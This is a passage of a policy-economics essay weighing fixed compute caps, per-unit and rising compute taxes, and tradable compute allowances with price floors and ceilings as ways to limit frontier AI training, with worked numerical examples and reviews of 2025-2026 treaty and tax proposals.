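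The main objection to a fixed cap is that its level is arbitrary. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Only four give a figure for the ban, and the figures range from 10^24 to 10^27. One of the four is another proposal by Miotti, with a limit 1,000 times higher than the one in his treaty. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which polled 166 experts, begins by noting that there is no agreement on which thresholds are appropriate or how to set them. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* argues that compute measures neither capability nor risk, though Cohere develops AI models and so has an interest in the answer.

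MIRI largely accepts the objection. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and say they would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can predict that before training it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues for setting the limit conservatively because the dangerous level is unknown. Miotti also supports a conservative limit, since one that is too strict delays some safe systems, while one that is too loose could let a company build an uncontrollable system.

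This is a good reason to choose a low number, but it doesn't determine how low, and the proposed limits now differ greatly in effect. If David Sacks's estimate of 10^27 operations for the leading models is right, MIRI's limit would forbid new models with more than a thousandth of their compute, while Aguirre's limit of 10^27 would fall at about the frontier. Aguirre chose that number because no developer had yet trained a system that large. The arbitrariness of a cap isn't a reason to prefer a tax, because to set a tax the regulator would need to make the same guess about danger and also guess how developers would respond.

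### Knowing what a rival will do

A government that restricts its own developers wants to know how far its rivals could get in the meantime. Under a tax, a rival's developers can do any training run they are willing to pay for. If the rival government both funds the developer and collects the tax, the tax only moves money between its own accounts. An international body could collect the tax instead, but a rich state might think a lead in AI is worth the tax.

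With a fixed number, each side knows what the other has promised. Scher and colleagues point out that arms-control treaties often use numerical limits because numbers leave less room for argument about what a treaty means. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, and the naval powers agreed in 1922 to limits that required them to scrap dozens of large warships.

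A promise gives little assurance if a rival could break it quickly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause frontier AI. The agreement can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. If the stock of compute keeps growing during the pause, a secret project can catch up with the frozen frontier faster, which leaves the other country less time to respond. In one numerical example, cooperation can last through month 18.9, or through month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. In this model, a limit on training provides a temporary delay, and its length depends partly on the supply of chips.

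Better algorithms cause a similar problem. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run of 10^22 operations, small enough to need no approval under MIRI's draft, would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 today. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimates, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven.

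Miotti and Aguirre would respond by lowering the limit. Aguirre admits that compute might eventually stop being a useful measure, in which case governments would have to regulate capabilities or risks directly. MIRI would go further and restrict the research that produces better algorithms. Training runs above 10^22 operations could use only methods on an approved list, and governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that researchers need compute to test their ideas and that few people can push the frontier forward, both of which could help. It also expects AI systems to take over research tasks, which would make monitoring people less revealing.

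MIRI's voting rules could make it hard to tighten compute limits as fast as better algorithms weaken them. The head of the technical body may tighten a limit at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the executive council approves it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto. Scher and colleagues present the need for consensus as protection against pressure to relax the rules, but it also lets either country block a stricter limit.

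A compute tax would weaken over time, as a cap would, because each taxed operation would yield more capability every year. This is a reason to revise either rule often, and it counts against a cap mainly where the cap is harder to revise than the tax.

### Developers and states that could afford to pay

Aguirre expects lawsuits over AI to end in fines that are "inconsequential to these companies", and so wants executives to be personally liable. A compute tax might also be too small to deter developers. A developer that expects one training run to put it permanently ahead of its competitors might pay almost any tax a legislature would pass.

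A cap limits the compute used in a training run however much the run is worth to the developer, as long as the government enforces it. A high enough tax could also deter the run, but the regulator doesn't know what the run is worth to the developer, so it doesn't know how high to set the tax.

That condition is the argument's weak point, because if restraint costs far more than expected, a developer rich enough to absorb a tax can also afford heavy lobbying, and a powerful state can leave the treaty. America's first compute threshold only required companies to file reports, yet it did not survive a change of president. Miotti and Wasil's treaty lets a country withdraw on six months' notice. Aguirre's plan begins with an American pause that the government may lift if other countries refuse to follow. The arms-control record is also mixed. Japan renounced the 1922 naval treaty in 1934, and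 the United States left a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019, citing Russian violations.

Supporters of a cap can reply that it would give up fewer of AI's benefits than opponents fear. MIRI's agreement would let people keep using existing models, and Aguirre thinks narrower or less autonomous systems could supply almost everything people want from AI. Both claims are hard to test in advance, and the loss would depend heavily on whether the limit was 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP.

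MIRI's other reply is to attach severe consequences to leaving. A country would have to give twelve months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could sabotage or bomb its data centers. Scher and colleagues concede that this may not be enough, since North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. These threats would also be least credible against the United States and China, whose departure would matter most.

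The people behind these proposals know that governments aren't ready to adopt them. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) still say, in the conference version of the agreement, that the political will doesn't exist. The 2025 text outlines a gradual path starting with declarations and shared information, but *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against taking smaller steps first, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand.

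None of the three proposals would automatically loosen a cap that proved far too costly. Governments would have to agree to loosen it, and under MIRI's rules the United States and China would both have to consent. A country that couldn't get that consent would have to bear the cost or leave the agreement.

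## The case for a price on compute

Unlike a fixed cap, a compute tax limits what developers may have to give up, because a developer whose training is worth more than the tax can pay it and continue. Total compute then varies from year to year, which a regulator should want if each unit of compute does about the same harm.

### When each unit does the same harm

Suppose that every unit Alder and Birch use adds $45 million of expected harm, however many they use. A tax of $45 million per unit then leads them to use the right amount every year. If each unit turns out to be worth $30 million more than forecast, the developers use seven, and all seven are worth more than the harm they do. A cap of four would block three units worth $180 million to avoid $135 million of harm. If each unit is worth $30 million less than forecast, the developers use only two under the tax. Under the cap they would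 use two more, which are worth $50 million but do $90 million of harm.

In this special case the regulator can set the tax equal to the harm per unit without forecasting what AI models will earn. Developers then decide which training is worth the tax. They also know the price in advance, whereas under the cap it would jump from about $45 million to about $75 million in the year of high demand.

*What Do Policymakers Need to Know to Set Pigouvian Taxes and Subsidies?* (2026), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, shows that, contrary to what economists often say, a regulator needs to know more than the harm per unit if the scheme has fixed costs or the tax creates losses of its own. A compute tax would have fixed costs, such as meters and auditors, so the regulator would want at least a rough idea of how much compute it would cover.

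The assumption of equal harm is plausible for accidents and misuse that each new model makes slightly more likely, but less so if the harm depends on how far a model goes beyond existing ones. The first developer to train a model of a new size may add a lot of risk and the tenth very little, in which case a single rate would be too low for the first and too high for the tenth.

A tax also raises money, which a cap does only if the government auctions allowances. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, suggest spending some of it on AI oversight, which governments struggle to fund. They point out that tax authorities already know how to audit companies, and that Congress can pass a tax by simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Taxing AI is also popular. Ramzanali cites a poll in which 64% of voters in battleground states supported new taxes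 on AI and big tech companies.

Revenue from a price on compute could also pay for safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should fund such research. In one of Gan's scenarios, AI development at full speed has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe, and shifting compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts that to 14%. Gan assumed the 25% rather than estimating it, but the result suggests that how a government spends the revenue could matter a great deal.

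### Taxes that rise with the size of a run

In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz responds to a suggestion that governments put a small tax on each request to a language model. Mowshowitz objects that this would discourage everyday use, which carries little risk, and leave training untaxed. It might also encourage developers to train the most powerful model they could, so that each taxed request did more. Mowshowitz would instead tax training runs "in super-linear fashion", meaning that doubling a run's size would more than double its tax, but gives no rates.

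Another proposal, written for a hackathon on slowing AI progress, does give a formula. It calls itself a data tax, but it depends on the size of the model as well. In its simplest version,

Tax = Φ(P, D_f) − Φ(P, D_i)

Φ(P, D) = max(γ × P × D − E, 0)

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D_i is the amount of data, in bytes, used to train the model before this run, and D_f is the total by the end of the run. The rate γ, in dollars, differs between text, images and other kinds of data. E is an exemption, so a developer owes nothing until γ × P × D exceeds it. Because the formula counts earlier data, a developer can't avoid the tax by splitting training into many small runs.

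The proposal uses ChatGPT as its example, assuming 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of training text. A charge of $1 billion for that model requires a rate γ of about 1.27 × 10^-16 dollars. At the same rate, the charge for a small model that detects skin cancer would be 73 cents, even with no exemption.

Parameters multiplied by data is close to a measure of training compute, so a tax on that product is nearly a compute tax. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and a token is about four bytes of English text. On those figures, a run of 10^27 operations would owe roughly $85 billion. But the formula would miss much of the compute used in reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts at tasks and may need little new data.

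This tax charges the same rate for every operation above the exemption. Mowshowitz's would charge a higher rate for each additional operation, which makes a large difference for the largest runs. The table compares three hypothetical taxes that each charge $100 million for a run of 10^26 operations.

| Size of run | Tax proportional to compute | Proportional to its square | Proportional to its fourth power |
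|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2 × 10^26 | $200 million | $400 million | $1.6 billion |
| 5 × 10^26 | $500 million | $2.5 billion | $62.5 billion |
| 10^27 | $1 billion | $10 billion | $1 trillion |

The steeper the schedule, the less developers change the size of their runs when compute turns out to be worth more or less than expected, so a steep enough schedule works almost like a per-run limit. If every operation in a run is worth the same amount to a developer and that amount doubles, the developer would choose a run twice as large under the square tax, 26% larger under the fourth-power tax, and 8% larger under a tenth-power tax.

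The best answer a supporter of taxes can give to someone who fears that danger jumps at a certain size is a tax rate that rises with the size of the run. In Weitzman's formula, steeply rising damage weakens the case for a tax with one flat rate. If the regulator thinks the danger from a run rises steeply above 5 × 10^26 operations, it can make the tax rise steeply there too. It must know roughly where the rise begins, but it would need to know that to set a cap as well.

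A rising schedule still differs from a cap in two ways. First, it discourages large runs but doesn't limit total compute. Under the fourth-power tax, ten runs of 10^26 would owe $1 billion in total, while one run of 10^27 would owe $1 trillion, so developers would have a strong reason to disguise one large run as ten small ones. Second, it allows a run of any size if the developer pays the tax. No company could pay $1 trillion today, but a government could, because it would be paying its own treasury.

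### Taxes meant to raise revenue

Most of the AI taxes that politicians proposed in 2026 have aims other than preventing catastrophe. Former presidential candidate Andrew Yang wants the United States to tax AI instead of labor (Angelo, 2026, *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it's time to 'stop taxing labor'*). Senator Ron Wyden wants an excise tax on data centers (Becker, 2026, *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers*). Taxes like these might slow AI a little, but nobody has set their rates based on the risk of catastrophe.

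The most careful study of such taxes is Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026). They ask how governments could raise money if AI replaced most human work and labor income largely disappeared. They distinguish taxes on computing equipment from taxes on the services people buy from it. A tax on chips or data centers is a tax on capital and discourages companies from building things that would make everyone richer. In a shorter article, *The future of tax policy* (2026), they compare it to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". A tax on AI services works like a sales tax if only the final consumer pays it, and they think governments could use one much sooner.

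They would save compute taxes mainly for a later stage, when AI systems run their own companies and reinvest most of what they earn. In a simple version of their model, the best tax rate on those systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) develops the idea of taxing services. At a 10% tax rate, a developer that charged a customer $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents. Businesses that use AI to make something else would be exempt. Cloud companies would check the number of tokens against their own records. If that check failed, the government could charge a standard amount for each kind of model.

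Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing FLOP partly because algorithms improve. If a developer's model becomes able to generate the same website code with half the operations, a FLOP tax raises half as much revenue, even though the model replaces just as much human work. Better algorithms also weaken a FLOP tax meant for safety, but a token tax could not replace it because it does not tax training.

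A tax rate chosen to raise revenue is almost no guide to the right rate for catastrophic risk. Korinek and Lockwood state in a footnote that they leave harms such as existential risk out of their analysis. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion. A 10% tax set to raise revenue would come to $100 million. At $10 million a life, as before, a one-in-a-billion chance that the run kills everyone would justify a charge of $80 million, and a one-in-a-million chance would justify $80 billion. Experts' estimates of the risk differ by far more than a factor of a thousand, so the right rate for that risk could be trivial or high enough to stop training altogether.

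The two kinds of tax also succeed in opposite ways. The Tax Policy Center observes in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI. A safety tax that stopped every dangerous run would collect nothing from them.

### The dispute over lost investment

Compute taxes became a public controversy in the spring of 2026. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, told the *Wall Street Journal* that one would be a sensible way to slow automation. Brian Albrecht, chief economist at the International Center for Law & Economics, replied with *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026). He relies mainly on a 1971 theorem by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees that a government raising revenue should tax final consumption, not the inputs to production. Compute is an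 input to drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, so taxing it makes all of them more expensive. Ostertag (2026) also opposes a tax in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, expecting it to slow productivity growth and move investment abroad.

This is a strong argument against taxing compute for revenue, but a much weaker one against taxing it for safety, because the theorem concerns the most efficient way to raise money. Economists who accept it also accept taxes on activities that harm others, and Korinek and Lockwood list such taxes among the standard lessons of their field.

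Albrecht anticipates this reply and doubts that compute does harm on balance. Each training run may teach the rest of the industry something, and AI may lead to inventions whose value its developers never capture. If these benefits outweigh the harms, the government should subsidise compute. He doesn't claim that they do, and he distrusts such arguments in general, since anyone can assert that AI will do great good or that it will soon kill everyone. A regulator can still subtract the benefits from the harms. If a unit of compute does $45 million of harm and brings others $20 million of benefits, the tax should be $25 million. But both numbers would be guesses, and the guess about catastrophe would usually have the larger effect on the tax.

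The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues in *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* that using less AI would do far more harm than good. The harm from AI that it considers is mostly job losses, and it assumes that the tax would probably fall on tokens. Its examples, such as medical research and translation, are uses of finished models. Under a tax on the largest training runs, people could still use existing models for all of these, though they would wait longer for better ones.

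One objection is that making compute more expensive could make developers less careful, because they also need compute for safety work and may cut that first. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers who compete to build a risky technology and choose how much to spend on safety. When the developers are alike, a higher compute price makes the outcome safer only if performance scales faster with spending than safety does. A government could exempt safety research from the tax, but developers would then have a reason to relabel ordinary research as safety research, and the two can be hard to tell apart.

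Developers also disagree about the danger, and Gan cites a 2023 study by Guerreiro and colleagues which found that taxes are not enough when they do. A developer worried about its own models will hold back even if the tax is low, but one that sees no danger will train whenever the expected profit exceeds the tax. A regulator most needs to stop the second developer, which may be able to pay almost any tax.

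Supporters of a tax can answer that a high willingness to pay is sometimes a good reason to let a run go ahead. If a run would bring enormous benefits and the tax covers its full expected harm, stopping it would be a mistake. This argument holds only if the developer's expected profit reflects benefits to society. A developer may value a run because it would take customers from rivals or give the company unusual power, neither of which benefits anyone else. A flat tax is a weak restraint on such runs, and a steeply rising one is stronger provided developers pay before they train, because a tax bill that arrives after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it.

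### Untaxed countries and a minimum price

Albrecht expects that if the United States taxed compute alone, developers would move their training runs to Canada, the Gulf states or anywhere else with cheap power and lower taxes. A national cap has the same weakness. Under either policy, the government could apply the rule to any company that sells AI in its market, wherever the company trains its models. Mowshowitz notes that a tax on training is easier to enforce than one on use, partly because officials who find a model in use can ask whether anyone paid tax on it. Applying the rule to sellers gives a country with a large market some leverage, but it wouldn't cover a foreign military that trains a model for its own use.

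Several countries could instead agree on a minimum tax. In *Voting on Prices vs Voting on Quantities in a World Climate Assembly*, Weitzman imagines an assembly that sets global climate policy by majority vote. It votes either on a single carbon price, with each country keeping the revenue it collects, or on total emissions, with permits divided by a formula agreed beforehand. If the United States and China set a price on compute in the same way, they would have to agree on one number but not on how to divide a fixed total, and neither would send money abroad.

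Such an agreement would need a rule to stop governments from refunding the minimum tax to their developers as subsidies. It would also need some large members. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a "coalition of the willing" could introduce token taxes together, citing the EU's success in passing its AI Act despite American opposition. They also cite a less encouraging precedent, in which the United States threatened European countries with tariffs for taxing digital services.

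If countries don't agree, each has to choose its own instrument. Mideksa and Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, study several governments whose countries harm one another through pollution and whose cost surprises are unrelated. They find that each government does best for itself by applying the original slope rule to its own marginal cost and marginal benefit, whatever the others do.

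*Pricing Pollution* (Mideksa 2020) shows that what is best for each country can be bad for all of them. Suppose two countries each have a cost slope of c = 1 and face the $20 million surprises used earlier, and marginal damage to each country rises by b = 0.6 with every unit of compute either uses. A country that switches from a cap to a tax saves its developers an average of $200 million. The swings in its compute add $120 million of expected harm at home, so it gains $80 million. But they also add $120 million of expected harm in the other country, so the two together lose $40 million.

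A minimum price would stop countries undercutting one another, but it wouldn't remove these swings. In Mideksa's example, two countries that selfishly set their caps too loose still end up about 1.6% better off than under the best taxes they could have agreed on.

The problem grows when the same surprise hits every country at once, because the swings no longer cancel. A new training method that made compute more valuable everywhere would be one such surprise. Mideksa finds that taxes in every country are the best arrangement only if the slope of marginal cost exceeds the slope of each country's marginal benefit by a factor of roughly 2n², where n is the number of countries. With 200 countries, that factor is about 80,000. The condition would be much milder for compute, because few countries host frontier training. If only two did, the slope of each one's marginal cost would have to be more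 than three times that of marginal damage to the whole world.

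## The case for tradable allowances with a price floor and ceiling

A regulator unwilling to accept either the unknown cost of a fixed cap or the unknown total compute under a tax can issue tradable allowances with a price floor and ceiling. At the floor or the ceiling, the system works like a tax, so developers use less compute than the cap allows when cutting back is cheap and more when it is expensive.

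### Why the best collar can't be worse than a tax or a cap

Marc Roberts and Michael Spence analysed a scheme of this kind in *Effluent Charges and Licenses under Uncertainty* (1976). In their scheme, a regulator issues pollution licences that firms can trade, pays a subsidy for each licence a firm leaves unused, and charges a fee for each unit a firm emits without a licence. No firm would sell a licence for less than the subsidy or buy one for more than the fee, so the subsidy acts as a floor on the market price and the fee as a ceiling. Firms can emit any number of unlicensed units if they pay the fee.

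A tax and a cap are extreme versions of this scheme. If the floor and the ceiling are both $100 million, developers pay $100 million per unit of compute however many allowances exist, as they would under a tax. If the floor is zero and the ceiling is higher than anyone would pay, the number of allowances fixes the total, as it would under a cap. Because the regulator's options include every tax and every cap, the best combination of floor, ceiling and number of allowances is at least as good as the best tax or the best cap.

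This argument holds whether the damage curve is flat or steep. It doesn't commit anyone to a price ceiling that developers might reach, since someone who wants a fixed cap can accept the argument and still say that the best ceiling is infinitely high.

The argument also applies only to a collar set at the best possible levels. A regulator chooses one number for a cap or a tax, but three for a collar (the number of allowances, the price floor and the price ceiling), and a badly chosen collar can easily do worse than a good tax.

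### A collar when damage is flat

In the earlier example, one unit is 1% of the compute that developers would use without a rule. The cap is 60 units, the expected allowance price is $100 million, and compute turns out to be worth $20 million a unit more or less than expected. With flat damage (b = 0.25), the tax was better than the cap by $150 million on average. The table adds two collars, both with the cap at 60 units.

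| Rule | Units forgone if compute is worth $20 million more | Units forgone if it is worth $20 million less | Average gain over the fixed cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap of 60 units | 40 | 40 | – |
| Collar from $90 million to $110 million | 30 | 50 | $137.5 million |
| Tax of $100 million | 20 | 60 | $150 million |
| Collar from $96 million to $104 million | 24 | 56 | $160 million |

When compute is worth more than expected, the allowance price under the fixed cap rises to $120 million. With a ceiling of $110 million, developers buy ten extra allowances, stopping when another unit is worth only $110 million to them. The ten units are worth $1,150 million in total and add $1,012.5 million of expected harm, so the net gain is $137.5 million. When compute is worth less than expected, a floor of $90 million leads developers to use ten fewer units than the cap allows, and the net gain is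 the same.

This wide collar does worse than the tax because it stops developers too early. At the $110 million ceiling, another unit would add only $102.5 million of harm, so it would be better if they used more. With the ceiling at $104 million, they use 76 units, where marginal damage is also $104 million. Marginal damage likewise equals the price when the $96 million floor binds. The narrow collar therefore produces exactly the amounts a regulator would choose if it knew the true cost.

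It can do this only because the example has just two possible surprises, and the regulator can set one price for each. With other surprises, the same collar misses:

| Compute worth more than expected by | Ideal units forgone | Fixed cap | Tax of $100 million | Collar from $96 million to $104 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 38.4 | 40 | 38 | 40 |
| $10 million | 32 | 40 | 30 | 34 |
| $20 million | 24 | 40 | 20 | 24 |
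| $40 million | 8 | 40 | 0 | 4 |

If surprises instead follow a bell curve with the same variance, the narrow collar gains about $157 million over the fixed cap, the wide one gains about $142 million, and the tax still gains $150 million. When damage is flat, most of the benefit comes from letting compute vary at all. The narrow collar beats the tax by only about $7 million, which a regulator could lose by setting the floor and ceiling slightly wrong. If damage were steeper, the best collar would be wider and closer to a fixed cap.

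Roberts and Spence also showed that a regulator could get nearer to the ideal by issuing several kinds of licence, each with its own subsidy and fee, to follow the damage curve in as many steps as it liked. For compute, it could sell the first eight extra allowances at $101 million each, the next eight at $103 million, the next eight at $105 million, and so on. Developers would then buy eight extra allowances if compute were worth $10 million more than expected and 16 if it were worth $20 million more, which is the right number in both cases.

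In *Optimal Rewards for Economic Regulation* (1978), Weitzman replaced the steps with a smooth schedule. A firm receives a price for each unit it produces but pays a penalty that grows with the square of its distance from a target quantity. As the penalty rises from zero to a very high level, the schedule moves from a pure price to a pure quantity. In the flat case, the equivalent schedule would charge developers $100 million for the 60th unit of compute, and the charge would rise by $0.25 million with each further unit.

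A single developer facing that schedule would always choose the ideal amount. With several developers, the right charge for one depends on how much compute the others use, so separate targets for each are only an approximation. Trading avoids this problem because every developer faces the same allowance price, and the regulator can base its extra sales on the total.

### A strict cap with a ceiling

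William Pizer applied the hybrid to climate policy in a 1997 working paper, *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited: The Case of Climate Change*. His version has no floor. The government hands out permits up to a target and sells more to anyone who will pay a fixed "trigger price". In his simulations, the best carbon tax had five times the expected gain of the best fixed limit. A fixed limit at 1990 emission levels had an expected loss of $3 trillion, and adding a trigger price of $50 per ton of carbon turned this into an expected gain of $150 billion.

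The ceiling helps so much because it limits the damage from a cap that is far too strict. Suppose that in the flat case the regulator mistakenly sets the cap at 20 units instead of 60, which costs an average of $1 billion. If the regulator also sells extra allowances at $104 million each, developers use 76 units when compute is valuable and 36 when it isn't, and the result is $140 million better than a fixed cap of 60.

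This makes a ceiling attractive to a government that has to satisfy both people who want a strict target and people who fear its cost. But developers in this example exceed the cap every year, whether compute is valuable or not. The policy is therefore a tax of $104 million, and the target of 20 units has no effect on the amount of compute. People who supported the policy because of the target might reasonably feel misled.

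Pizer's result also depends on the kind of harm he studied. One year's emissions add little to the carbon dioxide that has built up over more than a century, so the marginal damage line is nearly flat. If a regulator thinks compute is similar, a strict cap with a moderate price ceiling is a fairly safe choice. A regulator that fears a damage threshold between 20 and 76 units would conclude from the same figures that this policy is unsafe.

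### How a regulator holds the floor

The simplest floor is a reserve price at auction, below which the regulator refuses to sell. If compute is worth $20 million less than expected, developers would pay only $80 million for the 60th allowance. With a reserve price of $96 million, the regulator sells 44 allowances and keeps the other 16.

A reserve price fails if the regulator has given away too many allowances. Suppose it gave developers 50 and planned to auction only ten. Even if it withheld all ten, the other 50 would trade at $90 million each. To restore the floor, it would have to buy back six at $96 million each, which would cost $576 million. A legislature might promise this when it passed the law and then decline to spend the money. The regulator could instead charge developers a fee equal to the gap between the market price and the floor for each allowance they use.

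The regulator also has to decide what to do with the unsold allowances. If it cancels them, the amount of compute used falls permanently when developers find it cheaper to cut back than to buy allowances. If it offers them again the next year, the floor mostly delays their use.

### How a regulator holds the ceiling

With no limit on sales at the ceiling price, the regulator in the example sells 16 extra allowances at $104 million when compute is unexpectedly valuable, and it would have to sell more if compute were worth even more.

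If a reserve of allowances backs the price ceiling, the reserve can run out. Suppose it holds ten allowances. Developers buy all ten, total compute rises to 70 units, and the price settles at $110 million, above the ceiling. This brings back some of the uncertainty about cost, but the regulator can promise that total compute will not exceed 70 units.

Reserve allowances can come from several places, which differ in how well they preserve the cap:

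- **New allowances on top of the cap.** The real maximum is then 70 units, and the regulator should judge 70, not 60, against the danger.
- **Allowances held back from the cap.** The regulator issues 50 and keeps ten, so the total never exceeds 60. But 50 allowances would trade at $110 million even in an ordinary year. With a ceiling of $104 million, developers would buy six from the reserve, leaving only four for a real surprise. A reserve of this kind needs a higher ceiling.
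- **Allowances borrowed from later years.** The total over several years stays the same if the regulator really does tighten the later caps. Developers that have just lobbied for relief will probably ask it not to.
- **Allowances left unsold at the floor.** In the example, the 16 unsold in a cheap year exactly cover the 16 extra ones needed in an expensive year. This works only if the cheap year comes first.

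Borrowing and reusing allowances leave the long-run total unchanged, which is most of what matters for carbon dioxide. Timing could matter much more for compute than for emissions if the danger comes from a single very large run. A regulator could keep a per-run limit in force whatever the allowance price, so developers could use extra allowances for more runs but not for a run above the limit.

A limited reserve also gives developers a reason to buy early if they expect it to run out, and a rich developer might buy all of it to keep its rivals from training. The regulator could limit each developer's purchases to compute it has already scheduled and cap its share of the reserve.

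If a government enforces a cap only with fines, the fine acts as a price ceiling, even if the law doesn't set one, and developers can exceed the cap by any amount at that price. If the fine is $150 million a unit and developers have no other obligation, they will pay it whenever an allowance would cost more. The fine then works the same way as the fee in Roberts and Spence's scheme. To make the cap a real limit, the government has to make violators surrender future allowances, shut down their training runs, or face other penalties that they can't settle with money.

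### What the two prices do to investment

An allowance price rewards developers for finding ways to use less compute, and the floor and ceiling change that reward. Suppose a developer could spend $95 million on research that would save it one unit of compute next year. Under the fixed cap, an allowance would cost either $120 million or $80 million, so the expected saving is $100 million and the research is worthwhile.

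With a ceiling of $104 million and no floor, the expected saving falls to $92 million, and the developer would drop the project. With a floor of $96 million and no ceiling, the expected saving rises to $108 million. With both, it is again $100 million, but the actual saving cannot fall below $96 million. A lender would therefore find the project safer than under the fixed cap. A regulator that wants developers to prepare for scarce compute has a reason to pair any ceiling with a floor.

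For carbon, that would nearly settle the argument, since burning less coal for the same electricity is an improvement. For compute, whether using less is an improvement depends on what the developer learns. Better algorithms get more capability from each operation, so a high allowance price rewards research that weakens a cap fixed in FLOP.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026) argue in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that American limits on chip exports pushed Chinese developers to use compute more efficiently, and that DeepSeek matched leading models at a fraction of the cost of training and running them. They welcome this result, but a government that tries to hold back dangerous capabilities by making compute scarce could encourage the same efficiency gains. A price ceiling would reduce the incentive to economize on compute and a price floor would strengthen it, so a floor makes more sense if the regulator also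 tightens the cap as algorithms improve.

A price ceiling also affects how many chips developers buy. Under a fixed cap, a company that builds a large data center for training may be unable to get enough allowances to use it. If the regulator sells unlimited allowances at the ceiling price, the company knows it can always buy enough to train, at no more than that price. Developers may therefore build more, which raises demand for allowances in later years and enlarges the industry with an interest in keeping the ceiling low.

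### Proposals to trade compute

Three proposals from 2026 would use tradable allowances to limit AI in some way, but only the first would apply them to training compute.

| | Christoph | Bornstein and Bedi | *AI 2040: Plan A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs an allowance | Compute for high-stakes training runs | Power for running finished models | Building chips and robots |
| Who gets allowances | Developers, partly through auctions | Covered companies, free, in proportion to their use | The highest bidder |
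| Main aim | Reward safer development | Efficiency, access for smaller companies, lower emissions | Slow growth while researchers work on safety |

Joel Christoph's World Economic Forum article *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposes a cap on the total compute used for high-stakes training runs in a given period. A regulator would identify these runs by their compute and by signs of capability. Each developer would need permits for its compute, with the number adjusted by a "risk multiplier" based on independent evaluations. Developers with stronger safeguards and a lower risk of misuse would need fewer permits per unit of compute.

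If a run uses 10 units of compute, a developer with a multiplier of 0.5 would need 5 permits and one with a multiplier of 2 would need 20. Ordinary trading treats a unit of compute as equally harmful whoever uses it, and the multiplier addresses this weakness. But the number of permits then no longer fixes the amount of compute. A cap of 60 permits would allow 60 units if every multiplier were 1, and 120 if every developer brought its multiplier down to 0.5. That increase would be fine if the evaluations measured risk accurately, but if developers had merely learned to pass them, the compute allowed would double without becoming any safer.

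A lot of money would depend on those evaluations. At $100 million a permit, a developer that lowered its multiplier from 1 to 0.9 would save $100 million on a ten-unit run. Christoph compares the scheme to the rules requiring banks to hold more capital against riskier loans, and accepts that bank regulators face the same trade-off between measurement, gaming and enforcement.

He mentions neither a price floor nor a ceiling in his article. It is surprising that he omits a floor, because he describes how the EU's carbon market started with too many permits and the price crashed. An auction reserve price would be easy to add, since he already expects to auction permits. He would spend the revenue on audits and evaluation in countries that can't afford them.

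Under the proposal, the regulator would enforce the scheme with random audits and escalating penalties, to make compliance cheaper than evasion. If the regulator has a one-in-ten chance of catching an undeclared unit and a permit costs $100 million, the fine must exceed $1 billion a unit, or a developer that cares only about money will do better by cheating. The fine has to rise with the permit price, so a price ceiling would make the necessary fine easier to calculate.

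Bornstein and Bedi deliberately leave training out, because they think a cap on the compute used for AI development would be harsh, unrealistic and bad for research. They want to reduce the cost and pollution of running AI models and give smaller companies a way to earn money from being efficient. Each company would receive free allowances according to the formula

A = O × B × C

Here O is the number of operations the company performs for its customers, B is a benchmark for the power needed per operation, and C is an adjustment that is normally 1. A company that needs the benchmark amount of power per operation gets enough allowances for all its work, and one that needs half as much can sell half its allowances.

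In the paper's model, a company weighs better performance against the cost of computing. If it uses x operations, the remaining error in its models is 1/x^k, where k measures how quickly performance improves, and each operation costs a. Its best choice is to use (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) operations. An allowance price of p per operation (b in the paper) adds to the cost, because the company could have sold the allowance, and its best choice falls to (k/(a + p))^(1/(k+1)). If k = 1 and both a and p are 0.01, the allowance price cuts its use from 10 operations to about 7.1.

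This proves less than it appears to, because the model takes the allowance price as given and would produce the same reduction if p were a tax. The model also treats the company's free allocation as fixed, although the formula gives more allowances to a company that performs more operations. Bornstein and Bedi note that existing schemes set benchmarks as high as 90% of the average. At that level, a company of average efficiency would eventually get back nine-tenths of an allowance for each one it used, and would have little reason to cut back.

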